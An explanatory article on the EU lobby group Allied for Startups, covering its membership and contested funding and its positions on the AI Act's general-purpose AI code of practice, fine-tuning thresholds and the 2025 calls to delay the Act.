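# Allied for Startups, the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the calls to delay the AI Act

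## Allied for Startups and the EU rules on general-purpose AI

Allied for Startups (AFS) is a Brussels-based federation of startup associations that lobbies the European Union on laws affecting young technology companies. One of these is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In spring 2025 AFS signed two industry statements asking for a simpler code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Over the following year it also lobbied on the amendments that postponed parts of the Act. In the same period, other companies and business groups were campaigning to "stop the clock", meaning to delay the start of duties under the Act. AFS's aims only partly overlapped with that campaign.

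### Members and leadership

In *Shaping policy, empowering innovation*, Allied for Startups (AFS) traces its origin to 2013, when its founder Melissa Blaustein got to know Marie Ekeland, Simon Schaefer, Michael McGeary and Gianmarco Carnovale after a startup policy event in London. The network grew from 14 members to more than 40, and Blaustein stepped down after ten years. AFS joined the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby the EU institutions, on 1 September 2015, under the number 634665118544-37. It has been a Belgian non-profit since 29 March 2016, according to Companyweb's *Information about Allied For Startups*.

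The members of Allied for Startups (AFS) are associations, not companies. In *Encouraging Collaboration, Fueling Innovation*, AFS offers membership to organisations that represent startups at national level. Its *Our team* page lists a Continental Council with people from France Digitale, the Dutch Startup Association, Danish Entrepreneurs, Startup Hungary, the Estonian Founders Society, Roma Startup and Britain's Startup Coalition. Germany's Startup-Verband is also a member. The Startup-Verband's entry in the German lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), gives it 1,034 members as of July 2024 and lists AFS among seven bodies it has joined. Another of the seven is the European Startup Network, so AFS is not the only European federation that can claim to speak for German founders.

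Schaefer, one of the group from 2013, became president in March 2025, according to Allied for Startups' *The latest news*. Serena Borbotti-Frison, director-general since 2024, previously ran a French association that supports people entering politics. The head of policy, Vasco Pereira da Silva, knows EU lawmaking first-hand, having worked at Portugal's permanent representation in Brussels from 2021 to 2024.

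### Money, and the question of whom AFS speaks for

AFS also has corporate partners, which Allied for Startups' *The Power of our Community* lists separately from its members. On 16 June 2025, Allied for Startups (2025) announced Delivery Hero, a Berlin delivery group operating in almost 70 countries, as a corporate partner. Pereira da Silva said the company's support allowed AFS to keep pushing for "smarter regulation". Later partners have closer ties to startups. Allied for Startups' *Startup Ecosystem* records that the technology accelerator imec.istart joined in March 2026, and Allied for Startups (2026) announced a partnership with the investment platform SeedBlink that June.

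This raises an obvious question. Does AFS speak for startups, or also for the large firms that support it?

In October 2022, three members of the European Parliament, Paul Tang, René Repasi and Christel Schaldemose, made a formal complaint to the Transparency Register. They said Google, Amazon and Meta had used smaller organisations, including AFS, as fronts while Parliament and the member states negotiated the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. According to Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying*, the three alleged that such groups took money and instructions from the large companies while presenting themselves as representatives of small business. Lomas (2022), in *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints*, reported the reply of Inés Moreno-Alonso, who spoke for AFS at the time. She said AFS was a member-supported organisation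 of over 40 independent, non-profit associations that voted each year on its policy mandate, and that it fully complied with EU lobbying rules. Her reply explained who sets AFS's policy but not who funds its work.

The campaign groups LobbyControl, based in Cologne, and Corporate Europe Observatory, based in Brussels, have continued to make the charge. Both investigate corporate lobbying and argue for curbing it. Their briefing for parliamentarians, *Is Big Tech lobbying you?*, lists AFS among "astroturfing" associations, a term for lobbying that imitates a grassroots movement. The list names Apple and Amazon as the backers of another association, but for AFS it gives only "US Big Tech in general", with no sums.

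The official figures are weak evidence too. LobbyFacts' *Allied for Startups asbl (AFS)*, a data card drawn from the EU register, shows declared lobbying costs of €100,000 to €199,999 for 2020 and four lobbyists, equivalent to three full-time posts. LobbyFacts flagged the sum as so high that AFS might have over-declared it. But in October 2025, LobbyControl (2025) reported that AFS had under-reported its lobby budget for years, and that the register had made it correct its entry after a complaint from LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory. The 2020 range is therefore a poor guide to what AFS spent when it was lobbying on the code of practice. The correction does not establish who supplied the budget.

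AFS answered Corporate Europe Observatory again in February 2026, this time over the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* lists AFS among the groups that replied to the accusation of trying to weaken or halt the law. Allied for Startups (2026) rejected the claim and said it supported consumer protection, but warned that broad limits on lawful targeted advertising would harm early-stage firms most. It did not discuss its funding. Targeted advertising is also the main business of Google and Meta, so startups that buy advertisements may want the same rule as the companies that sell them. This is why AFS and Corporate Europe Observatory can interpret the same position differently.

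Shared positions of this kind are weak evidence of whether sponsors influence an association. An association can take a large company's money and still hold the view its members voted for, or it can drift, without anyone giving instructions, towards the member concerns that its sponsors share. Cases in which startups and large firms have different interests are better evidence. The rules on general-purpose AI contain several, because the law has to divide the work of compliance between the company that develops a model and the companies that build on it.

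### What the AI Act asks, and of whom

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI into tiers by use, as described in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring. It classed AI in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement as high-risk and required a conformity assessment before such a system could go on the market. This tier covered an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of all AI. Chatbots had lighter transparency duties, and most other software had none.

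A general-purpose AI model fits badly into this scheme because it can do many kinds of task and other companies can build it into many products. The same language model may draft advertisements in one product and rank job applicants in another. The Commission at first saw no need to define the category, reasoning that the law regulated only high-risk uses. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, added general-purpose AI to the text in November 2021, and the French presidency proposed requirements for it in 2022.

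The final Act puts duties on the model's provider, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that authorities can request, give information to downstream companies that build the model into their own systems, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and test it, including by adversarial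 testing, in which people try to make it misbehave.

These articles are short and general, and the code of practice turns them into procedures. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. Its chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign can show compliance with the law by following the code, while those that don't have the same duties but must prove compliance some other way. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must find another way to prove compliance on transparency and copyright. Although the code is voluntary, it was worth lobbying over because it would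 determine how much paperwork and testing the law meant in practice for most large providers.

High-risk systems come under a separate part of the Act, whose duties apply to a finished system and its use. The provider may well be a small company selling a product such as software that screens job applications. It must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. To show compliance, it can follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards issued by the European standards bodies that give a presumption of compliance with the law. The code of practice does not cover these duties, so simplifying it would not have helped the maker of a hiring tool. Nor would language model developers have benefited from a delay to the rules for hiring tools.

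The two sets of rules also ran on different calendars in the Act as legislators adopted it in 2024:

| Date | What was to begin |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including by fines; most duties for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery; deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

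Model providers therefore had a year in which the law bound them but the Commission could not yet fine them. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Industry asked for more time, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026) recounts, and legislators later moved the date.

### What AFS wanted in 2023

AFS never opposed having an AI law. In *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups*, an early letter to members of the European Parliament, it welcomed the idea of an AI governance body and asked for startups to have a seat in the talks on standards and guidelines. When Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, Moreno-Alonso called for a "harmonised and proportionate" Act that kept to a risk-based approach (Allied for Startups, *AI Act Plenary vote*, 2023).

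Allied for Startups objected to rules for the models themselves. The early letter had already warned against overregulating foundation models, the large models on which developers build other systems, because many startups depend on them to grow. The argument is that if compliance makes a model more expensive or keeps it off the European market, startups that build on it suffer even though the rule was not aimed at them.

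By autumn the request had hardened. Allied for Startups' *AI Act Open Letter* (2023), dated 23 October and also posted on its website as *Industry Statement on the Risks of GPAI Regulation for Startups*, opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI and foundation models. The first reason it gave was legal uncertainty. The Act judged a system by its intended purpose, and a general-purpose system by definition has no specific purpose. AFS argued that rules aimed at a type of technology would therefore conflict with the approach of the rest of the law, and that startups could no longer tell from an AI's purpose whether it counted as risky.

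A test based on purpose cannot reach a model that has no fixed purpose, but this premise supports the opposite conclusion about as well. Legislators could leave such models alone or write a different test for them. They wrote a different test and kept the purpose test for finished products, so the maker of a hiring tool still checks whether hiring is on the high-risk list. The uncertainty that did arise is narrower and affects companies that retrain or adapt someone else's model, which must work out whether they have become providers themselves.

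The day after the letter, Parliament, the Council and the Commission met for a trilogue, one of their closed negotiating rounds. Afterwards, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a tiered approach seemed within reach, with stricter duties mainly for the leading providers, most of them from outside Europe. Parliament was giving up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models. A blanket exemption would therefore have spared the largest American developers the most.

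Some of those developers had asked for much the same thing. According to Schyns, Google argued in 2022 that responsibility should lie with the companies that adapt a general-purpose model to a high-risk task, and Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI in the Act. The drawback for a startup that adapts such a model is that it must answer for a product whose central component it did not build and cannot fully inspect, which is why Article 53 requires the model's provider to give it information.

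Yet startups were on both sides of this line. Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, all young European companies, develop their own models and later signed the code of practice. They had reasons unrelated to Google to dislike rules on models. Some startups could therefore hold AFS's 2023 position in their own interest, even though it matched what the largest providers wanted and left aside a protection useful to startups that build on other companies' models. This does not show whether sponsors influenced AFS's position.

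Negotiators reached a political deal in December, after France, Germany and Italy had held up the talks by resisting binding rules for foundation models. On 10 December AFS responded with *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023). AFS welcomed the ambition to create a first legal framework for AI, but complained that the result had moved far from the Commission's original risk-based approach, which had "promised to allow for startup innovation to thrive". In its October letter, however, AFS had criticised the Commission's text, calling its responsibilities for high-risk systems "overburdening". "Last-minute" is a fair description of the tiered scheme, which took shape only in the final weeks, though general-purpose AI had been under discussion for two years.

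A day later AFS announced a partnership with the law firm Steptoe to help startups comply with the Act, according to the AFS press list. The agreed law now included duties on model providers, and the debate moved to the code of practice that would spell them out. AFS signed its two joint statements on the code in April and May 2025.

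## What Allied for Startups asked of the code of practice

### Drafting the code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the rules on general-purpose models, organised the drafting and appointed outside experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means and how a company should govern it, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025). The European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* invited model providers, downstream companies, other industry organisations, civil society, rightsholders and academics to take part, so an association like AFS could apply.

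Nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening plenary on 30 September 2024, the European Commission reported, and an earlier public consultation had drawn almost 430 submissions. The chairs then published three drafts and collected written comments on each through a survey. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, with comments due in two weeks. The second followed on 19 December, with comments due on 15 January. The chairs acknowledged in the opening statement of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the short time since the previous round had limited them mainly to clarifications and essential details. The third draft came out in March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. The final text was due in May, but the Commission received it only on 10 July. Thirteen experts wrote the code and more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed,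 according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The surveys were for registered participants and observers. Some published their answers, including ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, which published its comments on the first draft. Allied for Startups published no comment on the first two drafts, and it is unclear whether it joined the plenary or answered any of the surveys. A statement on its website about the risks of regulating general-purpose AI is dated 24 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, but the text is the group's 2023 letter about the then-unfinished AI Act.

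On 17 January 2025, two days after the second survey closed, BSA (2025), which represents makers of business software, and seven other industry groups publicly complained that the code was going beyond the Act, particularly on copyright, and that the process was rushed. Stieffatre, in *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*, quoted their objection to "extra requirements of [a] political or legislative nature". AFS does not list the groups' statement among those it signed, but four months later it signed much the same complaint, as did BSA.

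### The April and May statements

AFS published the first of its two joint statements on 3 April 2025, four days after the survey on the third draft closed. In *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, the signatories called that draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step. They said it still relied on heavy reporting duties, which clashed with the Commission's promise to simplify regulation. Their most specific request was that the Commission urgently settle which duties apply to companies that fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on their own data), because these companies could not tell which duties they would take on.

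They urged the Commission and the member states to finish the code, but did not ask anyone to suspend the rules. They described the Act as a framework for balancing innovation with safeguards. This was a considerable change for AFS, which in 2023 had opposed any regulation of these models.

Most of the April signatories were national technology associations, such as Germany's Bitkom and Spain's Ametic, but the exact list varies between sources. A copy on the Czech Confederation of Industry's website has 15 names, including France's Numeum. Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI* also has 15, but with Danish Entrepreneurs instead of Numeum, and its introduction mentions only 12 organisations besides Allied for Startups. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* gives a total of 12 associations. The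 lists may differ because some signatories joined late.

The second statement, *Putting Simplification into Action*, followed on 26 May with ten signatories. Only AFS and Italy's Anitec-Assinform had also signed in April. The newcomers included CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and ITI, three associations whose members include the largest American technology companies. This statement was more detailed. It listed four problems in the third draft:

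- mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments
- complex requirements for notification and reporting
- copyright measures outside the scope of the Act
- an unclear effect on downstream companies

The signatories asked for the final text to be much simpler and less prescriptive, and for the Commission to take a similar approach in its guidelines and its template for summarising training data. They also wanted "sufficient time to comply". They warned that companies might decide not to sign the code if it stayed as it was.

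Neither joint text mentions startups, except in the names of signatories. Allied for Startups' own summary, *Industry Joint Statement Calling For Simplification of the EU GPAI Code*, describes the draft as a burden on developers, "especially startups", and adds a request for practical guidance for startups that build and deploy general-purpose models. It leaves out outside assessors, copyright and the request for more time, all of which the group had co-signed.

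Both statements came too late for the survey and went to policymakers instead of the chairs. This made sense because the chairs could write the code but not approve it. Fortune (2025) reported in late March that the Commission would review the final draft before deciding whether to approve it, and the AI Board, made up of member-state representatives, also assessed the result. A public letter could put pressure on the people making that decision. The signatories may also have answered the survey, so the timing alone does not show that they avoided the ordinary procedure.

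### What became of the objections

The complaint about third parties had some basis in the Act, since Article 55 requires testing but does not require outsiders to do it. The final safety chapter still calls for independent external evaluators. A provider can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The May signatories therefore did not get rid of outside assessment, but these exceptions mean it is not strictly mandatory.

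The notification and reporting requirements also stayed. Much of this burden comes from the Act itself, so a voluntary code could not remove it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The code sets deadlines for these reports, as short as two days when an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

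Both sets of duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk, so they do not cover a startup that builds a product on someone else's model or trains a small model of its own. The transparency chapter matters more to these smaller developers, and in the final code it includes a standard form for documenting a model.

The copyright duties, by contrast, bind small providers too. The chairs dropped the third draft's request that providers make reasonable efforts to find out whether datasets obtained from others respected website owners' refusals to have their content collected. The final chapter keeps measures on the provider's own web crawling, on outputs that infringe copyright and on complaints from rightsholders.

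It is still open to argument whether what remains goes beyond the Act. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the code's stated aim of helping providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". A critic can reply that the drafters failed to achieve this. The Act already requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs, so the disagreement is over how much detail the code may add. Digital Watch's *Creative industries raise concerns over the EU AI Act* reports that rightsholders were unhappy too, with music and other creative organisations asking the Commission to reconsider parts of how it was implementing Article 53, including the final code.

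Signatories got some leniency but no new start date. Under the Act, the code was due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began. It was published on 10 July, which left companies 23 days before the duties began on 2 August. The Commission promised that if a company signed the code but did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith during the first year. Companies that did not sign got no such promise. The delay of fines until August 2026 was not a concession, because it had been in the Act from the beginning. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after that first year ended.

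None of these changes can be credited to AFS. Industry groups had been making similar complaints since at least January, and techUK's *EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the final version as an attempt to answer criticism from various stakeholders.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

The request most relevant to startups concerned fine-tuning, and the European Commission answered it outside the code. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, explain when the Commission considers a company to be the provider of a model. They use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies such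 a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a startup wants to build software that screens job applications. It starts from an open model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The original training therefore took:

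6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

This is above 10^23, so the original is a general-purpose model. One third of the total is 2.4 × 10^23. The startup now fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of past applications:

6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10^18 operations

The threshold is 50,000 times higher, so the startup would have to train the same model on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. The startup does not become a model provider, but it is still the provider of a hiring tool and must meet the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems.

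If a startup cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines use a fixed figure instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the limit becomes one third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22, which is still nearly 7,000 times what the startup in the example needs.

Even a company that crosses the threshold is not responsible for the whole model. It has to document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But anyone who modifies a model with systemic risk heavily enough to become its provider must notify the Commission and carry out all the systemic-risk duties. That would take one third of 10^25 operations, which is more than four times the entire original training in the example and well beyond an ordinary fine-tuning project.

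The guidelines also reduced the number of small developers covered. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the working paper for the consultation had proposed 10^22 operations as the threshold for a general-purpose model, a tenth of the final figure. The Commission said it raised the threshold because the smaller models among its earlier examples came from academic groups and research non-profits and did not represent the models the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be.

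These numbers cast doubt on a figure Allied for Startups used in its October 2023 letter. It cited a survey in which 45 per cent of startups considered their AI system to be general-purpose AI, and argued that the proposed duties would therefore apply to them. Under the guidelines, very few of them would be model providers, because most startups build products on a model that another company has trained, and doing so does not make them its developer.

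The April signatories got most of the clarity they had asked for, though the guidelines do not show that their statement was the reason. The Commission opened its consultation on 22 April, 19 days after AFS published the statement, when work on the guidelines was probably well under way. It took comments from model providers, downstream companies, civil society and others until 22 May, and also drew on input from member states and its own research centre.

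The rules are still not completely clear, because the threshold is only indicative, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission expects more companies to cross the threshold as they use more compute to modify models, and says it may change its approach. In May 2026, its page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still showed the original version. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes further official answers on modified models, which depend on both who has operational control and how extensive the modification is.

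### The dispute over industry influence

AFS and its co-signatories called the draft too burdensome, but LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory argued in spring 2025 that model providers had used privileged access to the drafting to weaken the code. Critics had also warned in March that the third draft did too little to address systemic risks. The Commission replied that the code was a compromise, according to Fortune.

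Model providers did have opportunities that other participants lacked. According to theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the first draft drew on the public consultation and a separate workshop for providers. Shortly before the final text came out, Sifted reported that the Commission had invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to a presentation of the final draft, in a late attempt to win industry support.

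Such meetings have a practical justification. The code is voluntary and does little if the main providers refuse to sign it, and the drafters needed to know which tests and documents companies could realistically produce. But a voluntary code also gives companies bargaining power, because they can threaten not to sign, and Meta did refuse.

Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, two members of the European Parliament who oversaw the Act's implementation, acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting of the code, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. They still defended the code, saying it balanced the concerns of industry and civil society.

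Companies' reactions suggest that the text moved in their direction, though not as far as they wanted. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began", but the company still worried about slower development and deployment. Digital Watch's *EU finalises AI code as 2025 compliance deadline approaches* reports that CCIA Europe, which had signed the May statement with AFS, continued to call the code disproportionate. These reactions do not show whether the workshop, the surveys or political pressure caused the shift.

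The charge of privileged access concerns model developers, and there is no sign that AFS attended their meetings. Why AFS signed the May statement is harder to explain by startups' direct interests, since two of the four objections concerned duties that hardly any startup has. AFS may have signed because, as it had argued earlier, rules for large providers also hurt the startups that depend on them. That effect may be small, at least for the safety chapter. The think tank Bruegel judged that the safety and transparency requirements would add no compliance costs beyond those of developers' existing practices, and considered copyright the harder problem.

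## The calls to stop the clock and where Allied for Startups stood

In May 2025, AFS and its co-signatories asked for "sufficient time to comply", but they did not name a new date or ask for a change in the law. Others soon did both, and took their slogan, "stop the clock", from a measure the EU had used earlier that year to postpone parts of its sustainability rules for companies.

### From Poland's proposal to the Commission's refusal

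Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, applied the idea to technology law. In a note for the ministers' meeting of 6 June, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025), Polish officials suggested postponing laws for which compliance tools such as standards were not available. They named the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. They did not specify how long the delay should last, and presented it as an idea from stakeholders that deserved further analysis. The note lists 13 business groups that attended a Polish roundtable on simplification in April. They include DOT Europe and ITI, which signed the May statement with AFS, but not AFS itself.

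Ministers disagreed about delaying the Act. In *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, Andrews reports that the Czech deputy minister, Jan Kavalirek, wanted a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply. Spain's minister, Óscar López, said the point was to synchronise clocks, not stop them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, would not rule out postponing some parts if standards and guidelines were late.

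A few days later, Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, proposed a conditional delay in an interview with Bertuzzi (2025), *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He opposed an unconditional pause, but wanted to delay the high-risk duties until their standards were ready and, if the code of practice was not ready, to delay the general-purpose duties until it was. The Commission did not expect to propose amendments until the last quarter of the year, after the general-purpose duties began in August. As a stopgap, Standerski suggested that the Commission informally promise not to take member states to court in the meantime. Bertuzzi understood that the Commission was discussing a delay only for high-risk systems.

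The startups' letter came on 30 June. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, started drafting it after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a freeze, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). The signatories included Anton Osika of the coding company Lovable and the investor Harry Stebbings. They wanted an open-ended pause in the Act's rollout until the law was clear, mainly because the code was unfinished, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

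The signatories also feared that countries would apply the Act differently. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a video-generation company whose chief operating officer signed, told Sifted that without a common baseline each member state would have to interpret and enforce diverging rules. This worry is reasonable for high-risk systems, which national authorities supervise, but it is a weaker argument for delaying the general-purpose rules, which the Commission enforces for the whole EU.

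Three days later the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, published the best-known demand for a delay. The heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and other companies asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on both the general-purpose and the high-risk duties. They wanted it because guidelines, standards and the code were still missing, and because the extra time would allow the EU to simplify the rules further. The second reason would still have applied once the missing documents were published, so the companies were asking the EU to reopen the law as well as delay it.

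The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters "there is no stop the clock", and no grace period or pause, because the deadlines were in the law, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). The Commission could not have moved the August date without the agreement of Parliament and the Council, and the duties were to begin in four weeks.

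The refusal still left room for changes. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that another spokesperson had said "all options remain open" for the digital omnibus, the package of amendments the Commission was preparing. Regnier also told Kroet that officials were considering the end of 2025 for implementing the code, according to *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*. That would have given signatories of the voluntary code more time without changing when the legal duties began.

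On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts asked the Commission not to postpone any part of the AI Act. Signatories of their letter, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), include Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that accuses AFS of astroturfing. The signatories saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. They thought the sustainability package had gone well beyond its original aims, and warned that even "targeted changes" to digital law could do the same. They also wanted an impact assessment and a public consultation before any amendment.

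### Who signed

AFS did not sign the Champions' letter. It is not among the 50 signatories that RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* listed in July 2025, or the 58 now on the Initiative's website. Associations could sign the letter, as the European AI Forum and the German AI Association did.

Two of AFS's members are on the current list. Verena Pausder signed for the German Startup Association (Startup-Verband), which was among the original 50. Lucien Burm signed for the Dutch Startup Association, which joined later. Burm also sits on AFS's Continental Council.

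Neither Sifted nor FinTech Weekly's *EU AI Act Faces Backlash from Startup Leaders Demanding Implementation Pause* names AFS among the signatories of the startups' letter. Dom Hallas, who runs Britain's Startup Coalition, another AFS member, supported the campaign. Hallas told Sifted that the Act as structured would be "an anchor weighing down AI startups", but Sifted does not say that Hallas signed the letter.

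At least three of AFS's member associations publicly favoured a pause or a rethink, but AFS itself did not sign the letters. The demand for a two-year delay, which covered general-purpose models, therefore cannot be attributed to AFS. That does not mean AFS opposed a delay, and its other members may have held different views from these three.

### Four things called a pause

People used "pause" and "stop the clock" that year for proposals with quite different effects:

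| Proposal | What would wait | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| General stop | High-risk and general-purpose duties | Two years after the original dates |
| Delay until standards exist | High-risk duties only | August 2027 at the earliest, and six months after the standards and other tools are ready |
| Grace period for small firms | Duties in a firm's first year of adopting or developing AI, outside high-risk sectors | 2030 |
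| Halt to new digital laws | New legislation, not duties already in the AI Act | Depends on the proposal |

The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, led the campaign for the second. In *Help Europe Lead in AI*, it asked for a delay with a minimum length but no maximum. If the last standard had come out in December 2027, the duties would have started in June 2028, and if the standard had come out later, the duties would have started later too. The Alliance did not ask for a delay to the general-purpose rules.

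AFS's own argument about timing is closest to this one. In *AFS' Position on the Digital and AI Omnibus Proposals*, written after the Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025, Allied for Startups said of high-risk systems that startups could not be expected to meet "requirements that do not yet exist". But it also asked for "clear, fixed timelines", and a date that depends on when a standards committee finishes its work is not fixed. A startup planning a product needs to know when it must comply, and an open-ended delay would leave that date uncertain. It is unclear whether AFS signed the Alliance's letter.

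The grace period came from an event that AFS organised with OpenAI in Brussels on 23 September 2025. Sixty-three participants split into seven groups and had less than four hours to draft policies for increasing the use of AI. OpenAI and Allied for Startups published the resulting report, *Hacktivate AI*, in October. The sixth of its 20 proposals would let small and medium-sized firms experiment "without fear of penalties", on the grounds that the Act's deadlines might be too ambitious.

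The proposal is only a few lines long, and its main exception is ambiguous. It excludes "high-risk sectors", such as healthcare, but the Act mostly classifies AI by use rather than sector. A startup that makes a hiring tool might not consider itself part of a high-risk sector. If the exception covers every high-risk system, the grace period would relieve startups of little, because most other AI products have light duties or none. If it covers only sectors such as healthcare, the maker of the hiring tool could avoid some of the Act's most demanding rules during its first year. It is also unclear whether each firm would get one year, at any time before 2030, or an exemption lasting until then.

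The sixth proposal is not Allied for Startups (AFS) policy. The organisers included a disclaimer that the proposals were neither an official position nor an endorsement by AFS or OpenAI. Anissa Kemiche of the French technology association Numeum led the group that wrote the sixth proposal, whose members came from SAP, Volvo, Austrian Startups and other organisations. One member was an official from the EU's AI Office, but that does not make the proposal Commission policy. AFS did promote the idea, however. In its *Hacktivate AI Report*, it presents the 20 proposals as a "roadmap" and hopes that policymakers will use them.

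In October 2025, Allied for Startups asked in its own name for a halt to new digital laws. A halt would have stopped legislators from adding to the rules but would not by itself have changed any date in the AI Act.

### Can companies comply before the standards exist?

Nearly everyone who wanted a delay argued that companies could not follow unfinished standards. For high-risk systems, they were largely right about the problem. According to the European Digital SME Alliance, only 15 of the 45 technical standards required for the Act had been published, and nearly half were unlikely to be ready by August 2026. Eight of the 27 member states had designated the authorities that would supervise the market. Only one had a working regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

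"Cannot comply" is still too strong. Harmonised standards are optional, so the maker of a hiring tool could design its own checks on data quality and human oversight and document why they satisfied the law. But the maker would be guessing at what an authority would accept, and might have to redo the work when the standard appeared. A large company can take that risk because it can pay the lawyers and engineers. A startup with one product may decide to wait, so the argument is a good reason to help small firms in particular.

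There were other ways to help companies besides a delay. By the autumn Poland was asking to postpone the penalties for high-risk systems instead of the duties, according to CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*. Poland also wanted authorities to recognise alternative solutions where standards were missing. At the Hacktivate event, a group led by Hallas proposed that Europe quickly adopt two existing international standards, ISO 42001 on managing AI and ISO 27001 on information security. Companies could have used these, but both concern how an organisation runs its processes. The Act's high-risk duties apply to a particular product, so certification to these standards would have covered only part of them.

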